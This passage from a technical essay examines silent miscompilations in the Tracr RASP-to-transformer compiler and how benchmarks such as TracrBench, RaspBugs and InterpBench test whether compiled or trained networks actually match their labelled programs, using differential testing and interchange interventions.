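| 3, 2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 each for "4" and "6" | 4 | 5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 each for "3", "6" and "9" | 3 | 6 |
| 3, 2, 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 for "4", 1/4 each for "8" and "12" | 4 | 7 |

The network could never have returned 7, because 7 is not a product of a token and a position and so has no dimension.

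On this account, the network multiplies the most common token so far by the number of tokens, instead of computing the running sum. Ties go to the smaller token. The two results match at every position only if all tokens are the same, so the network gets just 3 of the 81 possible four-token inputs completely right. Almost any test would have exposed the fault, but nothing in the compilation prompts a user to run one.

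### Two aggregates in a row, and a position that selects nothing

The second program, with its variables renamed here, uses each token as an address:

```
sel = select(indices, tokens, ==)    # read the position whose index equals the token
first = aggregate(sel, indices)
second = aggregate(sel, first)
```

On the input 1, 2, 3, 4, the four positions have the indices 0, 1, 2, 3. The first three positions read from indices 1, 2 and 3. The last would read from index 4, which doesn't exist, so it selects nothing and gets `None`. The variable `first` is then 1, 2, 3, `None`. In the second step, the same selector reads `first` at indices 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives 2, 3, `None`, `None`, but the compiled network returned 2, 3, 0, 1.

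In issue 25, langosco suggested that the network treats `None` as 0, which would explain the third output. But the last position also selects nothing in the second step, so it should return 0 too, and the network returned 1.

The attention weights explain both. The variable `first` has five dimensions, for the values 0 to 4, and none for `None`. When a position selects nothing, its attention head attends almost entirely to the start token, which contributes a vector of zeros. Each ordinary position still gets a weight of about $e^{-50}$, or $2 \times 10^{-22}$. Normally, contributions this small are lost to rounding when the head adds them to a much larger number, but here there is no larger number, so they remain in the output.

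After the first step, then, the last position holds a very faint sum of all the one-hot vectors for the indices, with $e^{-50}$ in each of the dimensions for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The start position holds the same faint vector, since it also selects nothing. In the second step the third position copies the vector from the last one. The last position copies the vector from the start position and adds $e^{-50}$ times the value of `first` at each ordinary position, which are 1, 2, 3 and almost nothing. In units of $e^{-50}$, the final entries are:

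| Position | "0" | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | First largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

This matches the reported 0 and 1. It is also a reconstruction, but it correctly predicts an output that the simpler explanation does not. The network had nothing to return at either position, and the decoder turned leftover values of about $10^{-22}$ into ordinary-looking answers.

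Whether this counts as a miscompilation depends on what `None` means. If the network has to reproduce `None`, it is wrong on every input that leads to one. With four tokens drawn from 1 to 4, those are the 175 of 256 possible inputs that contain a 4. If `None` means that any output is acceptable, the network is right on all 256. One comparison in Tracr's test suite skips the positions where the expected output is `None`, which suggests that the developers leaned towards the second reading.

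That reading is reasonable when the `None` appears only in the output, but riskier inside a longer program. If a later step converts the variable to a number, the nearly empty vector becomes a 0 (to within $10^{-22}$), and the steps after that handle it the same way as a real 0. An average over several positions would then include it.

### A count that needed a steeper staircase

On 16 January 2024 langosco added the chained aggregates to issue 11 and linked the cases in pull requests 13 and 14. David Lindner, first author of the Tracr paper, reopened the issue the same day. The advice in the thread was to raise `mlp_exactness`, which controls how steep the steps are in Tracr's numerical MLPs. At least the case in pull request 14 was suspected to come from an approximation error in the selector-width block, which counts how many positions a selector picks out. langosco answered that the suggested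 value of 100 was already the default, but the program from pull request 14 compiled correctly at 120. The other cases stayed wrong.

The arithmetic of the block fits this diagnosis, because larger counts need steeper ramps. If the boundary lies midway between neighbouring values, a slope of 100 is enough for counts up to 6 and a slope of 120 for counts up to 7. If the ramp can use the whole gap, the limits are 9 and 10. Either way, increasing the slope from 100 to 120 raises the limit by one. If the diagnosis is right, the change repaired that program at that length but would probably not have been enough for a slightly longer input.

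The value that worked is also outside the range of 1 to 100 that Tracr's documentation describes as reasonable. The compiler could have detected that 100 was too low, because it is given the maximum input length, which determines the largest count and therefore the slope needed. But the published code neither raises the slope to fit the length nor warns the user.

The tests for this block didn't cover the problem either. One has "works for long sequences" in its name and uses inputs of 20 and 50 tokens, but it builds the block without running it. The tests in the same file that check counts use at most five tokens.

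It makes sense that a higher `mlp_exactness` didn't help the running sum or the chained aggregates. The running sum uses only lookup tables for categorical variables, which have no ramps, and the chained aggregates need no MLP. The case in pull request 13 is harder to explain because the thread contains no description of the program or its outputs, only a report that higher exactness didn't seem to help. It may have a different cause, or fixing it may require a much steeper slope than langosco tried.

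### What the validator checks

Tracr includes a validator meant to identify programs that Tracr can't compile correctly. In issue 11, whose title is a complaint about the validator, langosco ran it on an example input for both the running sum and the chained aggregates. Both times it returned an empty list, meaning it found no problems.

The validator has two parts, and neither checks the weights. The static part checks the program's encodings without running the program. For example, selectors may compare only categorical variables, and an aggregate must have the same encoding as the variable it aggregates. The compiler runs this part automatically and stops with an error if the program breaks a rule.

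The dynamic part runs the RASP program on one input from the user. It flags a numerical aggregate over anything other than 0 and 1. It also flags a categorical aggregate if a result is not among the values that went in, which suggests that the head averaged values instead of copying one. The compiler doesn't run this part, so a user has to know to call it separately.

According to the thread, a commit (a recorded change to the code) fixed the problem after the first report. The fix was to the validator. In the published version, the validator's dynamic part flags the running sum on langosco's test input of 1, 2, 3, because the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5, which is not one of the tokens. But the program passes all the static checks, so the compiler still accepts it and builds the same faulty network.

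The improved check also has a gap, because it looks at values but not at how many positions the head reads. On the input 1, 3, 2, the running averages are 1, 2 and 2. These all occur among the tokens, so the validator would return an empty list. By the reconstruction above, the network would return 1, 2, 3 on this input, while the program returns 1, 4, 6. The network is wrong on 24 of the 27 possible three-token inputs, and the validator flags 22 of those 24, missing only 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2. This is a good rate for such a simple rule, but an empty list for one input shows only that the input broke none of the validator's rules.

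The chained aggregates pass even in the published version, because the dynamic check explicitly allows `None` as a result and every other value in the example was an input. The validator has no rule about counting, so it can't detect a staircase that is too shallow for the input length.

### Compiler bugs and broken rules

The running sum breaks the rule of Lindner and colleagues that a categorical aggregate may read at most one position. According to a comment in the code, a program that breaks this rule will compile to a model that silently gives wrong outputs, so in this sense the compiler behaved as documented. A program could follow the rule by counting the ones, twos and threes so far under a causal mask, then adding the counts with weights of 1, 2 and 3. Its intermediate variables would be three counts instead of an average, so it would also need a different label.

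The chained aggregates break no such rule, since each position selects at most one other. They use `None` as the default for empty selections, and the static check rejects any other default for a categorical aggregate. Tracr therefore requires a value that its networks cannot represent. Whether this is a bug or an undefined case is partly a matter of taste, but it is not a user error.

The counting failure in pull request 14 is the clearest candidate for an ordinary compiler bug, because counting is a supported operation and the program failed at the default settings. Tracr's incomplete list of values for averages is another candidate, although it appears in the code and not in these reports.

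| Case | Probable cause | Does the program break a stated rule? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum (issue 11) | Categorical average over several positions | Yes | The validator flags it on most inputs, but the compiler accepts it |
| Chained aggregates (issues 11 and 25) | No encoding for `None` | No | The validator passes it, and issue 25 links to no fix |
| Count (pull request 14) | Steps too shallow for the count | No | Correct at 120, but the default is still 100 |
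| Pull request 13 | Unknown | Unknown | Higher exactness didn't help |

DeepMind archived the repository on 10 April 2025, which made it read-only. Anyone who installs Tracr from there gets a compiler that still behaves as the table describes.

Whether a fault is a bug or a broken rule matters less to someone who uses the model in a benchmark than to whoever maintains the compiler, since the label is false in either case. Neither kind of fault triggers an error. The compiler can't check some rules by reading the program, because they depend on the input. It could check the slope of a staircase in advance, but it has no code to do so. In all these cases, the compiler produces valid matrices of the right size, so the network runs normally.

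The decoder then hides the remaining evidence of these faults. For a categorical output, it returns the value with the largest entry, even if that entry is small or barely larger than the others. In the running sum it returned 4 when 4 and 6 were tied, and in the chained aggregates it returned 1 when every entry was close to 0. A decoder that raised an error unless one entry was close to 1 and the rest were close to 0 would have caught both faults on the inputs that langosco reported. Users can make the same check, because Tracr's models also return the contents of the residual stream.

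### What bug reports can and cannot establish

A report like issue 11 contains a program, an input and two different outputs, and anyone can rerun it. One such case is enough to show that a program can compile without an error and still be compiled incorrectly. When the code is public, a report can also help people find the cause, which often shows which other programs are at risk. For Tracr, these include programs in which a categorical aggregate can read several positions or none, and programs that count beyond about six positions at the default settings.

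The reports are weak evidence of how common such faults are. They list failures but not how many programs people tried, and one user, who may have been testing unusual programs, collected all four cases. Many other users may have had faulty models and never compared them with the source, in which case four is far below the true number. The absence of newer reports doesn't mean much either, because the repository is archived and nobody can open new issues.

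The reports are also biased towards faults visible in the output. Langosco found the mismatches by comparing the final outputs of the program and the network. This comparison would miss a network that returned the right answers but computed an intermediate variable wrongly or never used it.

The share of existing compiled models with these faults is unknown, because no one appears to have published a systematic check. This would involve running each compiled model already used in benchmarks against its program and counting the disagreements.

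## What differential testing has shown

Counting the disagreements between programs and networks is a form of differential testing, a standard way to find faults in ordinary compilers. To test a compiler this way, a tester generates random programs, runs each one through two implementations of the same language and looks for differences. Nobody has to work out the right answers by hand, so a computer can make thousands of comparisons overnight.

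### Finding miscompilations in ordinary compilers

*Ratte* (Yu, Wu and Donaldson, 2025) applied the method to MLIR, a framework for building compilers, including ones for machine learning. The tool, also called Ratte, ran for about a week in total on an eight-core laptop and found eight previously unknown bugs. Six were miscompilations, and in the other two the compiler rejected valid programs.

A difference in outputs proves a fault only if the test program has a single correct result. Many languages leave some operations undefined, such as division by zero, and a compiler may then return anything. Yu and colleagues examined 1,000 arithmetic programs from an older generator and found that all of them compiled, but only 1.1% were free of undefined operations. Ratte avoids the problem by running an interpreter while it builds each program. The interpreter tracks the value of every variable,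 so Ratte never divides by one that is zero. `None` causes the same problem in Tracr, so a tester has to decide beforehand how to count it.

The two implementations also have to be independent enough not to share a mistake. A simple form of differential testing runs the same compiler with its optimisations on and off. This can't find faults in steps that every compilation goes through, and two of the six miscompilations were in such a step. Ratte's interpreter gave Yu and colleagues a separate reference. One of the two faults appeared when a program divided −2⁶³ + 1 by −1. The answer, 2⁶³ − 1, just fits into a signed 64-bit number, but the compiled code also calculated −2⁶³ divided by −1, which doesn't fit, and the final result became undefined. A tester who drew both numbers uniformly at random would hit this pair about once in 2¹²⁸ tries.

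Comparing two compilations of the same program would likewise have exposed only some of Tracr's reported faults. Compiling the counting program from pull request 14 with `mlp_exactness` at 100 and again at 120 would have exposed its fault, because only the network compiled at 100 was wrong. The same test would have missed the fault in the running-sum program, because both settings produce the same faulty lookup table. Comparing each network with its RASP program exposes both faults.

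### Faults in the software that runs the network

The software that runs a compiled network can also be faulty. Tracr's networks run in JAX, Google's numerical library, which uses a compiler called XLA. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports differential testing of the version of XLA for TPUs, Google's AI chips. This compiler already had more than 40,000 unit tests, which expand to nearly 200,000 cases and well over a million test runs. Differential testing still led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 were under review. Most of the fixed bugs were silent miscompilations, partly because Cano and colleagues focused the search on them.

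In one case, writing a value to position 5 of an array with 300 entries also overwrote position 261. The compiler had numbered the positions in an 8-bit format, which has only 256 values, so 5 and 261 got the same number. The fault doesn't occur on arrays of up to 256 entries, so tests on short inputs would have missed it, as with Tracr's counting block.

In another case, a program rounded numbers to 16 bits and subtracted the results from the originals to get the rounding errors. The compiler skipped the rounding, so all 131,072 errors came out as 0. When engineers split the calculation into separate steps, a common way to inspect it, the rounding was restored and the fault disappeared. Interpretability tools also read out intermediate values, which could in principle change how a compiler combines a network's operations, so the network might behave slightly differently under inspection.

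These particular bugs probably affected few compiled models. More than half of the fixes were in code for the processing units of TPUs, while compiled models are small enough to run on an ordinary processor. *TracrBench* also supplies its models for PyTorch, a different library. But when a network's output differs from its program's, the fault may lie outside the compiler from RASP to weights, and running the network again on other hardware or in another library can help to find the cause. The study also suggests that even a large suite of hand-written tests like XLA's is weak evidence that a compiler is free of silent faults, and Tracr's suite is far smaller.

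Differential testing also produces false alarms. In early runs, Cano and colleagues got far more false alarms than real bugs, for example because random inputs put negative numbers under a square root or two correct calculations rounded differently. They concluded that even 5% false alarms would make developers stop paying attention. Anyone who tests compiled models therefore has to choose a tolerance for numerical outputs that is loose enough to allow harmless rounding of 1/3 but tight enough to reject a count of 6.9 when the answer is 7.

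### TracrBench and its five steps

TracrBench uses differential testing to check the models in an interpretability benchmark. Its makers chose 121 simple tasks and had a GPT-4 model write a RASP program for each. They found 49 of these programs correct and wrote the other 72 by hand. A generated program had to pass five steps:

1. The RASP program runs without errors.
2. Its outputs match those of a hand-written Python function on 1,000 random inputs.
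3. Tracr's built-in validator finds no problem.
4. Tracr compiles the program into weights without an error such as a division by zero.
5. The compiled network gives the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs.

The inputs are lists of random length between 1 and 10, the maximum length for which TracrBench compiles its models.

Step 2 detects wrong programs and step 5 detects miscompilations. A program reaches step 5 only after giving the right answer on all 1,000 inputs, so if the network then gives a wrong answer on one of them, the fault must have entered during compilation or in the software that runs the network. Because step 5 reuses the same inputs, both steps miss any fault that depends on a rare pattern found in none of the 1,000 lists.

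The Python function is valuable because it is independent of both RASP and Tracr. When the list-reversing program and its network both use a causal mask, their outputs match but neither reverses the list, so only an outside reference such as a Python function reveals the mistake. The function will not catch an error, however, if its writer and the RASP program's writer misunderstood the task in the same way.

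TracrBench says the pipeline ensures that programs and networks are functionally equivalent throughout the dataset. But the generated programs are the only ones it explicitly reports running the pipeline on, and it gives no separate results for the 72 hand-written ones.

The published results also don't show how often step 5 found a fault. In a test of 101 tasks, GPT-4-turbo produced a correct RASP program for 57 within five attempts. It solved 96% of the tasks in Python, so most of the 44 failures probably came from its poor command of RASP. But the test counted a failure at any step, so the 44 could include correct programs that Tracr compiled wrongly. A breakdown by step would have given an estimate of how often Tracr miscompiles programs for ordinary tasks.

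### What 1,000 clean tests show

Suppose a network is wrong on a share $p$ of all inputs. If a tester draws $n$ inputs independently, the chance that none of them reveals the fault is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, this chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. A clean run therefore gives 95% confidence that the network fails on less than 0.3% of inputs. In general the limit is about $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.03% takes 10,000 tests.

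| Share of inputs with a wrong output | Chance that 1,000 tests miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99% |

Filtering with such tests removes the models with frequent faults but keeps many of those with rare ones. If 10% of a set of compiled models each failed on 0.1% of their inputs and the rest were perfect, about 4% of the models left after discarding every one that failed at least one of 1,000 tests would still be faulty.

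The 0.3% limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If TracrBench draws every length from 1 to 10 equally often, about 100 of its 1,000 lists have ten items, so a clean run gives a limit of only about 3% for lists of that length. With five possible tokens, ten-item lists make up 80% of the roughly 12 million possible inputs. About 100 tests are also single-item lists, although only five such lists exist.

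A compiler fault can be easy to find in one program and nearly impossible in another. At Tracr's default setting, the steps in its counting block are steep enough only for counts up to 9 at best. Suppose a count of 10 comes out wrong. A program that returns the length of a list then gives the wrong answer for every ten-item list, and 1,000 tests are practically certain to reveal the fault. In a program that counts how often each token occurs, the fault affects only lists of ten identical tokens. With five possible tokens, that is 5 of 9,765,625 ten-item lists, and 1,000 tests have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of including one.

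A tester who knew how the block works would immediately try ten identical tokens. Cano and colleagues used this approach on a large scale by having AI agents read the compiler's code and write tests aimed at its likely weak points. For Tracr, such tests would include inputs of the maximum length, inputs that repeat one token throughout, and inputs on which some position selects nothing. These tests can find faults that random inputs miss, but passing them doesn't provide an estimate of the failure rate, because the inputs aren't a random sample. When the vocabulary is small and the lists are short, a tester can also run every possible input.

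### Planting faults to measure a test suite

Another way to judge a set of tests is to plant faults and count how many the tests detect. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and each altered program is a mutant. In *Gradient-Based Program Repair*, Silva, Thorén and Monperrus (2025) built a suitable collection, RaspBugs, to study repairing faulty programs by compiling them with Tracr and training the resulting networks on correct examples. It contains 1,466 faulty versions of six RASP programs by Weiss and colleagues. The original programs sort lists, reverse them, count tokens, order tokens by frequency and check whether brackets balance.

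Silva and colleagues made the mutants with 15 kinds of small change, alone or in combination. In the token-counting program, for instance, one change makes each position select all tokens greater than or equal to its own instead of only equal ones. On the input a c d b a d, the program should return 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, but the mutant returns 6, 3, 2, 4, 6, 2.

For each of the six originals, Silva and colleagues drew 50,000 inputs of 2 to 10 tokens and recorded the correct outputs. They kept 5,000 of these as a test set. The mutants' accuracy on it ranges from 0% to 98%, with a mean of 36.69% and a median of 2%. How much damage a change does depends on its kind:

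| Change | Mutants with this change | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator, such as + to − | 1,055 | 17% | 0% |
| Comparison inside a selector, such as = to < | 968 | 26% | 0% |
| Whole-number constant raised by one | 131 | 69% | 96% |
| Comparison in an ordinary condition, such as < to <= | 330 | 84% | 96% |

Many mutants contain several changes, so the rows overlap.

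A single random input would expose about 63% of the mutants on average, since that is their mean failure rate. The hardest mutant is wrong on 2% of inputs, so ten random inputs would miss it 82% of the time and 100 inputs 13% of the time. With 1,000 inputs, the chance of missing any of the 1,466 mutants is negligible. TracrBench's tests would therefore catch nearly all faults like these. But RaspBugs can't be used to tell whether 10,000 tests are better than 1,000, because none of its faults affects as few as 0.1% of inputs. Silva and colleagues also used sampled inputs to decide which mutants were faulty, so they could have classified a mutant with a very rare fault as correct.

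A program can be 98% accurate and still fail completely at its task. Only about 2% of random sequences of two kinds of brackets, with lengths from 2 to 10, are balanced, so a checker that rejected every sequence would be right about 98% of the time. A test suite for this program should therefore include many balanced sequences.

RaspBugs is also limited as a measure of how well tests detect miscompilation, because its faults are in the programs, and Tracr may translate a faulty program correctly. To measure how well step 5 of a pipeline like TracrBench's works, someone would have to plant faults in the compiler itself, for example by giving the start token the wrong attention score or lowering `mlp_exactness`, and then compile correct programs with it.

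Silva and colleagues sorted their mutants in a way that could have revealed miscompilations. Some mutants failed to run as RASP programs, some failed to compile, some turned out to be equivalent to the original, and the rest went into the benchmark. They give the number only for the last group, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many mutants failed to compile or behaved differently once compiled. The paper describes Tracr's networks as strictly equivalent to their programs for a fixed vocabulary and length, but the cases in issue 11 contradict this.

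The benchmark's own check is also weaker than a direct comparison. Each compiled network had to be wrong on the same inputs as its mutated program, but it didn't have to give the same wrong answers. If the correct answer is 2, a program that returns 3 and a network that returns 4 still count as matching. Half of the mutants are wrong on at least 98% of inputs, and for them almost any broken network would pass. The 1,466 accepted pairs are therefore little evidence that Tracr compiled the mutants correctly.

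### Half a million random programs

Some researchers have compiled far more RASP programs to train *decompilers*, models that predict a network's source program from its weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) made a training set of about 533,000 programs and their networks. Their generator starts with the variables `tokens` and `indices`. It repeatedly applies a randomly chosen RASP operation to suitable variables and adds the result to the pool it can use next. Later, it removes variables after using them until only one remains, which becomes the output. The programs have 5 to 12 lines.

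Many random programs are unsuitable, so Thurnherr and Riesen ran each candidate on a set of test inputs and through Tracr's validator. They give examples of four kinds of reject:

- programs on which the compiler stops with an error
- programs that take minutes to compile instead of less than a second
- programs with more than 15 lines
- programs in which the validator finds an average that Tracr can't compile correctly

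They don't report what share of the candidates they discarded. They describe running the test inputs through the RASP program but don't mention comparing the results with the compiled network's outputs. If they made no such comparison, the filter would miss whatever the validator misses, including counts that are too high for the default setting and chains of aggregates that pass on a `None`. Random programs may well contain many such chains, because the generator doesn't ensure that every position selects something.

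On new programs, 73% of the decompiler's predictions were functionally equivalent to the source program. This shows that Tracr's weights contain enough information to identify much of the source, but not that they carry it out correctly. Tracr always turns the same program into the same weights, so a faulty translation also leaves a recognisable pattern. A decompiler trained on faulty translations could learn to predict the running-sum program from weights that don't compute a running sum, and the prediction would still count as correct.

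Baker's Cambridge master's thesis, *Inverse Tracr* (2023), took the same approach with hundreds of thousands of randomly sampled programs. It describes Tracr's networks as exact implementations of their source. One of its supervisors was Lauro Langosco, presumably the GitHub user who reported the running sum in issue 11 two months later. Large sets of random programs are likely to trigger compiler faults, for the same reason that Ratte's random programs exposed faults in MLIR.

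Such a dataset could provide the missing estimate of how often Tracr miscompiles. If program and network agreed in all 300 of a random sample of pairs, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the pairs in the dataset are visibly faulty. The estimate would apply only to random programs of this kind, which *TracrBench* criticises as often hard to decipher and unlike realistic algorithms. A sample from the benchmarks themselves would be more useful to their users.

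Even if testing found no disagreements, it would not establish which program a network follows. Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 programs from their dataset on the same 1,000 inputs. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, but only about 5% were duplicates in their code. Some of the code differences are trivial, such as taking the absolute value of a count that is never negative. Others may involve different intermediate variables, which can't be detected by comparing only outputs.

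## Checking the inside of the network by intervention

The compressed sorting network in Tracr's own paper is the clearest example of a network that gives the right answers but no longer matches its label. To compress a compiled model, Lindner and colleagues froze its weights and trained only a matrix $W$, through which every component reads from and writes to a smaller residual stream. Training minimised the sum of two terms:

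$$\mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_i \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2.$$

The first term compares the final outputs of the original and compressed networks, $f$ and $\hat f_W$. The second compares their outputs at each layer $i$ and was meant to make the compressed network compute the answer in the same way as the original.

This worked fairly well for `frac_prevs`. Six dimensions were enough to match the original network's 14. In an eight-dimensional version, the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own dimensions, and the network dropped the dimensions for the letters a, b and c, which the program doesn't need.

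For the sorting program, however, the cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the two networks' layer outputs reflected a difference in `target_pos`, the variable for each token's place in the sorted list. The compressed network seems to store it as a number instead of a one-hot vector. The second loss term penalises this kind of change but didn't prevent it.

Cosine similarity is an imperfect test of mechanism, though. Even if the similarity is low, the compressed network may still compute each token's target position and then move the token there, as the program does. A label would then be right about which component computes `target_pos` and wrong only about how it is encoded. Similarity can also be high when the mechanism is different. In the altered `frac_prevs` network, the second attention module reads the input dimension for x and ignores `is_x`. The network's activations are identical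 to the original's at every layer, so the cosine similarity is exactly 1, even though nothing uses `is_x`. To find out what a network uses, a researcher has to change an activation and see what happens to the output.

### Swapping activations between two runs

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records one component's activation, then runs the network on the base with that component's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the component holds the variable that the label assigns to it, the network's output should change just as the program's output would if the variable's value on the base were replaced by its value on the source.

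Consider a program that returns the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing brackets. At the last position of two short inputs, it computes the following:

| Run | Fraction of "(" | Fraction of ")" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: ( | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Source: ) ) ( | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Base, with the first fraction taken from the source | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A network that follows the program must return 0 in the third run, although neither input gives 0 by itself. If the network being tested still returns 1/3, nothing later in it uses the activation that supposedly holds the first fraction.

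*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the percentage of such swaps after which the network and a reference give the same output. One can estimate it for any pair of networks after deciding which component corresponds to which variable.

### Training a network to pass the test

Researchers can also train a network on this test. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used this approach because Tracr's weights look nothing like those of trained networks. Most are zero, for example. They started from interchange intervention training (IIT), a method that Geiger and colleagues had introduced in 2022. A compiled model serves as the reference $H$, and an ordinary transformer $N$ learns to behave like it under swaps. Write $I(M, b, s, V)$ for the output of model $M$ on base $b$ when the activation of $V$ comes from source $s$. The IIT loss is

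$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(I(H, b, s, V),\; I(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big),$$

where $V$ is a component of the reference and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the new network assigned to it.

This loss includes no swaps of components that have no counterpart in the reference. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that should compute $3x + 2$ and has three parts, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Such a network can have perfect accuracy and pass every swap of the circuit part while the other two parts still affect the output.

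For example, suppose the labelled part computes $3x + 2$, the other two compute $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds up all three. For $x = 1$ the output is $5 + 1 - 1 = 5$, which is correct. If the labelled part's value comes from a run with $x = 4$, the output is $14 + 1 - 1 = 14$, the value expected from the label. But if instead the part that computes $x$, which the label leaves out, gets its value from that run, the output changes to $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$.

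*Strict* interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for these cases:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; I(N, b, s, U)\big).$$

Here $U$ is an unlabelled component and $y_b$ is the correct output for the base. The loss is low if swapping $U$ makes no difference. A third loss compares the outputs without any intervention. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the strict loss, many unlabelled components had large effects on the output. Passing the ordinary test therefore doesn't establish which components form the circuit.

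The strict test still misses unlabelled parts that contribute a constant, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the labelled part computes only $3x$ and an unlabelled part always adds 2. Swapping the unlabelled part replaces 2 with 2, so the output doesn't change. Swapping in the labelled part's value from an input of 4 gives the expected $3 \times 4 + 2 = 14$. The network passes both tests even though the labelled part computes only part of the output.

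Swapping one component at a time can also miss backups. If two unlabelled components carry the same information, the network may rely on one whenever the other is disturbed, so neither appears to matter when swapped alone. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) improved the training procedure, and Gupta and colleagues used a variant of it for their later models. This variant swaps a random set of unlabelled components all at once, and each unlabelled component has a 50% chance of being in the set.

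### How InterpBench was built

InterpBench contains 86 of these semi-synthetic models. One follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found by hand in GPT-2, and the other 85 follow Tracr models. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the RASP programs for those 85, and the other 59 programs come from TracrBench.

The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while Tracr's usually have one or two, so some heads can stay outside the circuit. Each MLP in the Tracr model is mapped to the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each attention head is mapped to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The mapping covers only whole heads and MLPs. A label can therefore identify which head does a job, but not which directions in the residual stream hold the result, or whether the work happens in the head's $W_{QK}$ or its $W_{OV}$.

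Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the models in detail. They trained each on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs until it scored 100% on both intervention measures, IIA and its strict counterpart, on a validation set a fifth as large. The strict measure is how often swapping unlabelled components leaves the output unchanged. If each validation input served once as a base, a perfect score would limit the failure rate to between 0.01% and 0.08%, depending on the size of the set. The real limit is a little higher, because they also used that set to decide when to stop training.

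The other 69 models were trained to a slightly lower threshold. In *Add new models*, the user iarcuschin (the name matches that of Iván Arcuschin, the paper's second author) published ten of them with settings that let training stop at 99.9%. Many of the 69 fall just short of 100%. For example, the model that counts how often each token occurs scores 99.919% on the ordinary measure and 99.623% on the strict one. The strict score means that about one in 265 swaps of components outside its circuit changes the output.

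### Removing components in three ways

Gupta and colleagues then checked the labels of the 16 main models by replacing the activation of one component at a time and measuring how often the output changed. *Resample ablation*, which is the same as the interchange intervention, uses an activation from another input. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average activation over the dataset, and *zero ablation* uses zeros. If the label is right, components in the circuit should have large effects and all others should have none.

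The table shows how much the results for four of the models depend on the method. Each entry is the share of outputs that changed. If the components in a circuit have different values, the entry gives their range. For components outside the circuit, it gives the highest value.

| Program | Components | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x so far (`frac_prevs`) | In the circuit | 1.00 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.72–0.97 |
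| | Outside (highest) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Opening minus closing brackets | In the circuit | 0.71–0.99 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.82–0.98 |
| | Outside (highest) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Spam detection by keywords | In the circuit | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| | Outside (highest) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment of emojis | In the circuit | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| | Outside (highest) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

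Under resample and mean ablation, the labels hold up well. The worst result in the 16 models is the 0.09 for `frac_prevs`, which is small but odd for a model that supposedly scored 100% on the strict measure. Under zero ablation, half of the models have at least one unlabelled component that affects the output. In the bracket model, the median unlabelled component changes 75% of outputs.

Gupta and colleagues say the result may mean that the benchmark's circuits "are not entirely true", or may come from using zero ablation, which is widely considered unreliable.

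Both readings have some support. The spam detector supports the second, because zeroing the labelled component changes nothing, although swapping its activation changes every output. Zero ablation alone would wrongly suggest that the circuit lies elsewhere. A version of the first is also supported, because the strict loss allows an unlabelled head to add the same amount on every input. Zeroing such a head shifts the result, which matters most for programs with numerical outputs, such as the bracket program. Consistent with this explanation, Gupta and colleagues found that most of the unlabelled components with strong effects under zero ablation vary little between inputs. They also found a few exceptions whose role they could not explain. Whether a component that adds a constant belongs to the circuit is partly a matter of definition, as it is for connections that carry only position information.

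A harder test is to ablate all unlabelled components at once. With mean ablation, two of the 14 models with categorical outputs stayed at 100% accuracy, but others fell as low as 63%. The bracket model fell to 52.5% and the `frac_prevs` model to 0%. For `frac_prevs`, an output counted as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, its accuracy would be 84.1%, but its outputs are fractions between 0 and 1, and an error of 0.25 is enough to turn 1/4 into 1/2.

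Components with constant outputs can't easily explain this drop, because replacing a constant with its mean changes nothing. Some of the unlabelled components must therefore vary with the input, or at least with the position if the averages also ran over positions. This doesn't prove that they do part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can put a network into a state that no real input produces, and they expect realistic models to have the same problem. The 16 models were also trained only on single swaps. The later procedure, with many swaps at once, should make the other 69 more robust, but the paper reports joint ablations only for the first 16.

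Later work supports the suspicion about zero ablation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of candidate circuits and counted how often an intervention-based score ranked the worse one higher. On InterpBench this happened in 8.7% of comparisons with resample ablation, 12.0% with mean ablation and 28.9% with zero ablation. For circuits in pretrained language models the rates were 18.0%, 27.6% and 41.2%. Using several scores doesn't fully fix this, since three metrics all ranked the worse circuit higher in 3,019 of 45,267 InterpBench comparisons. If the study took InterpBench's labels as the truth, though, it can't show whether those labels are complete. A label that wrongly left out a constant contribution would make zero ablation look worse than it is.

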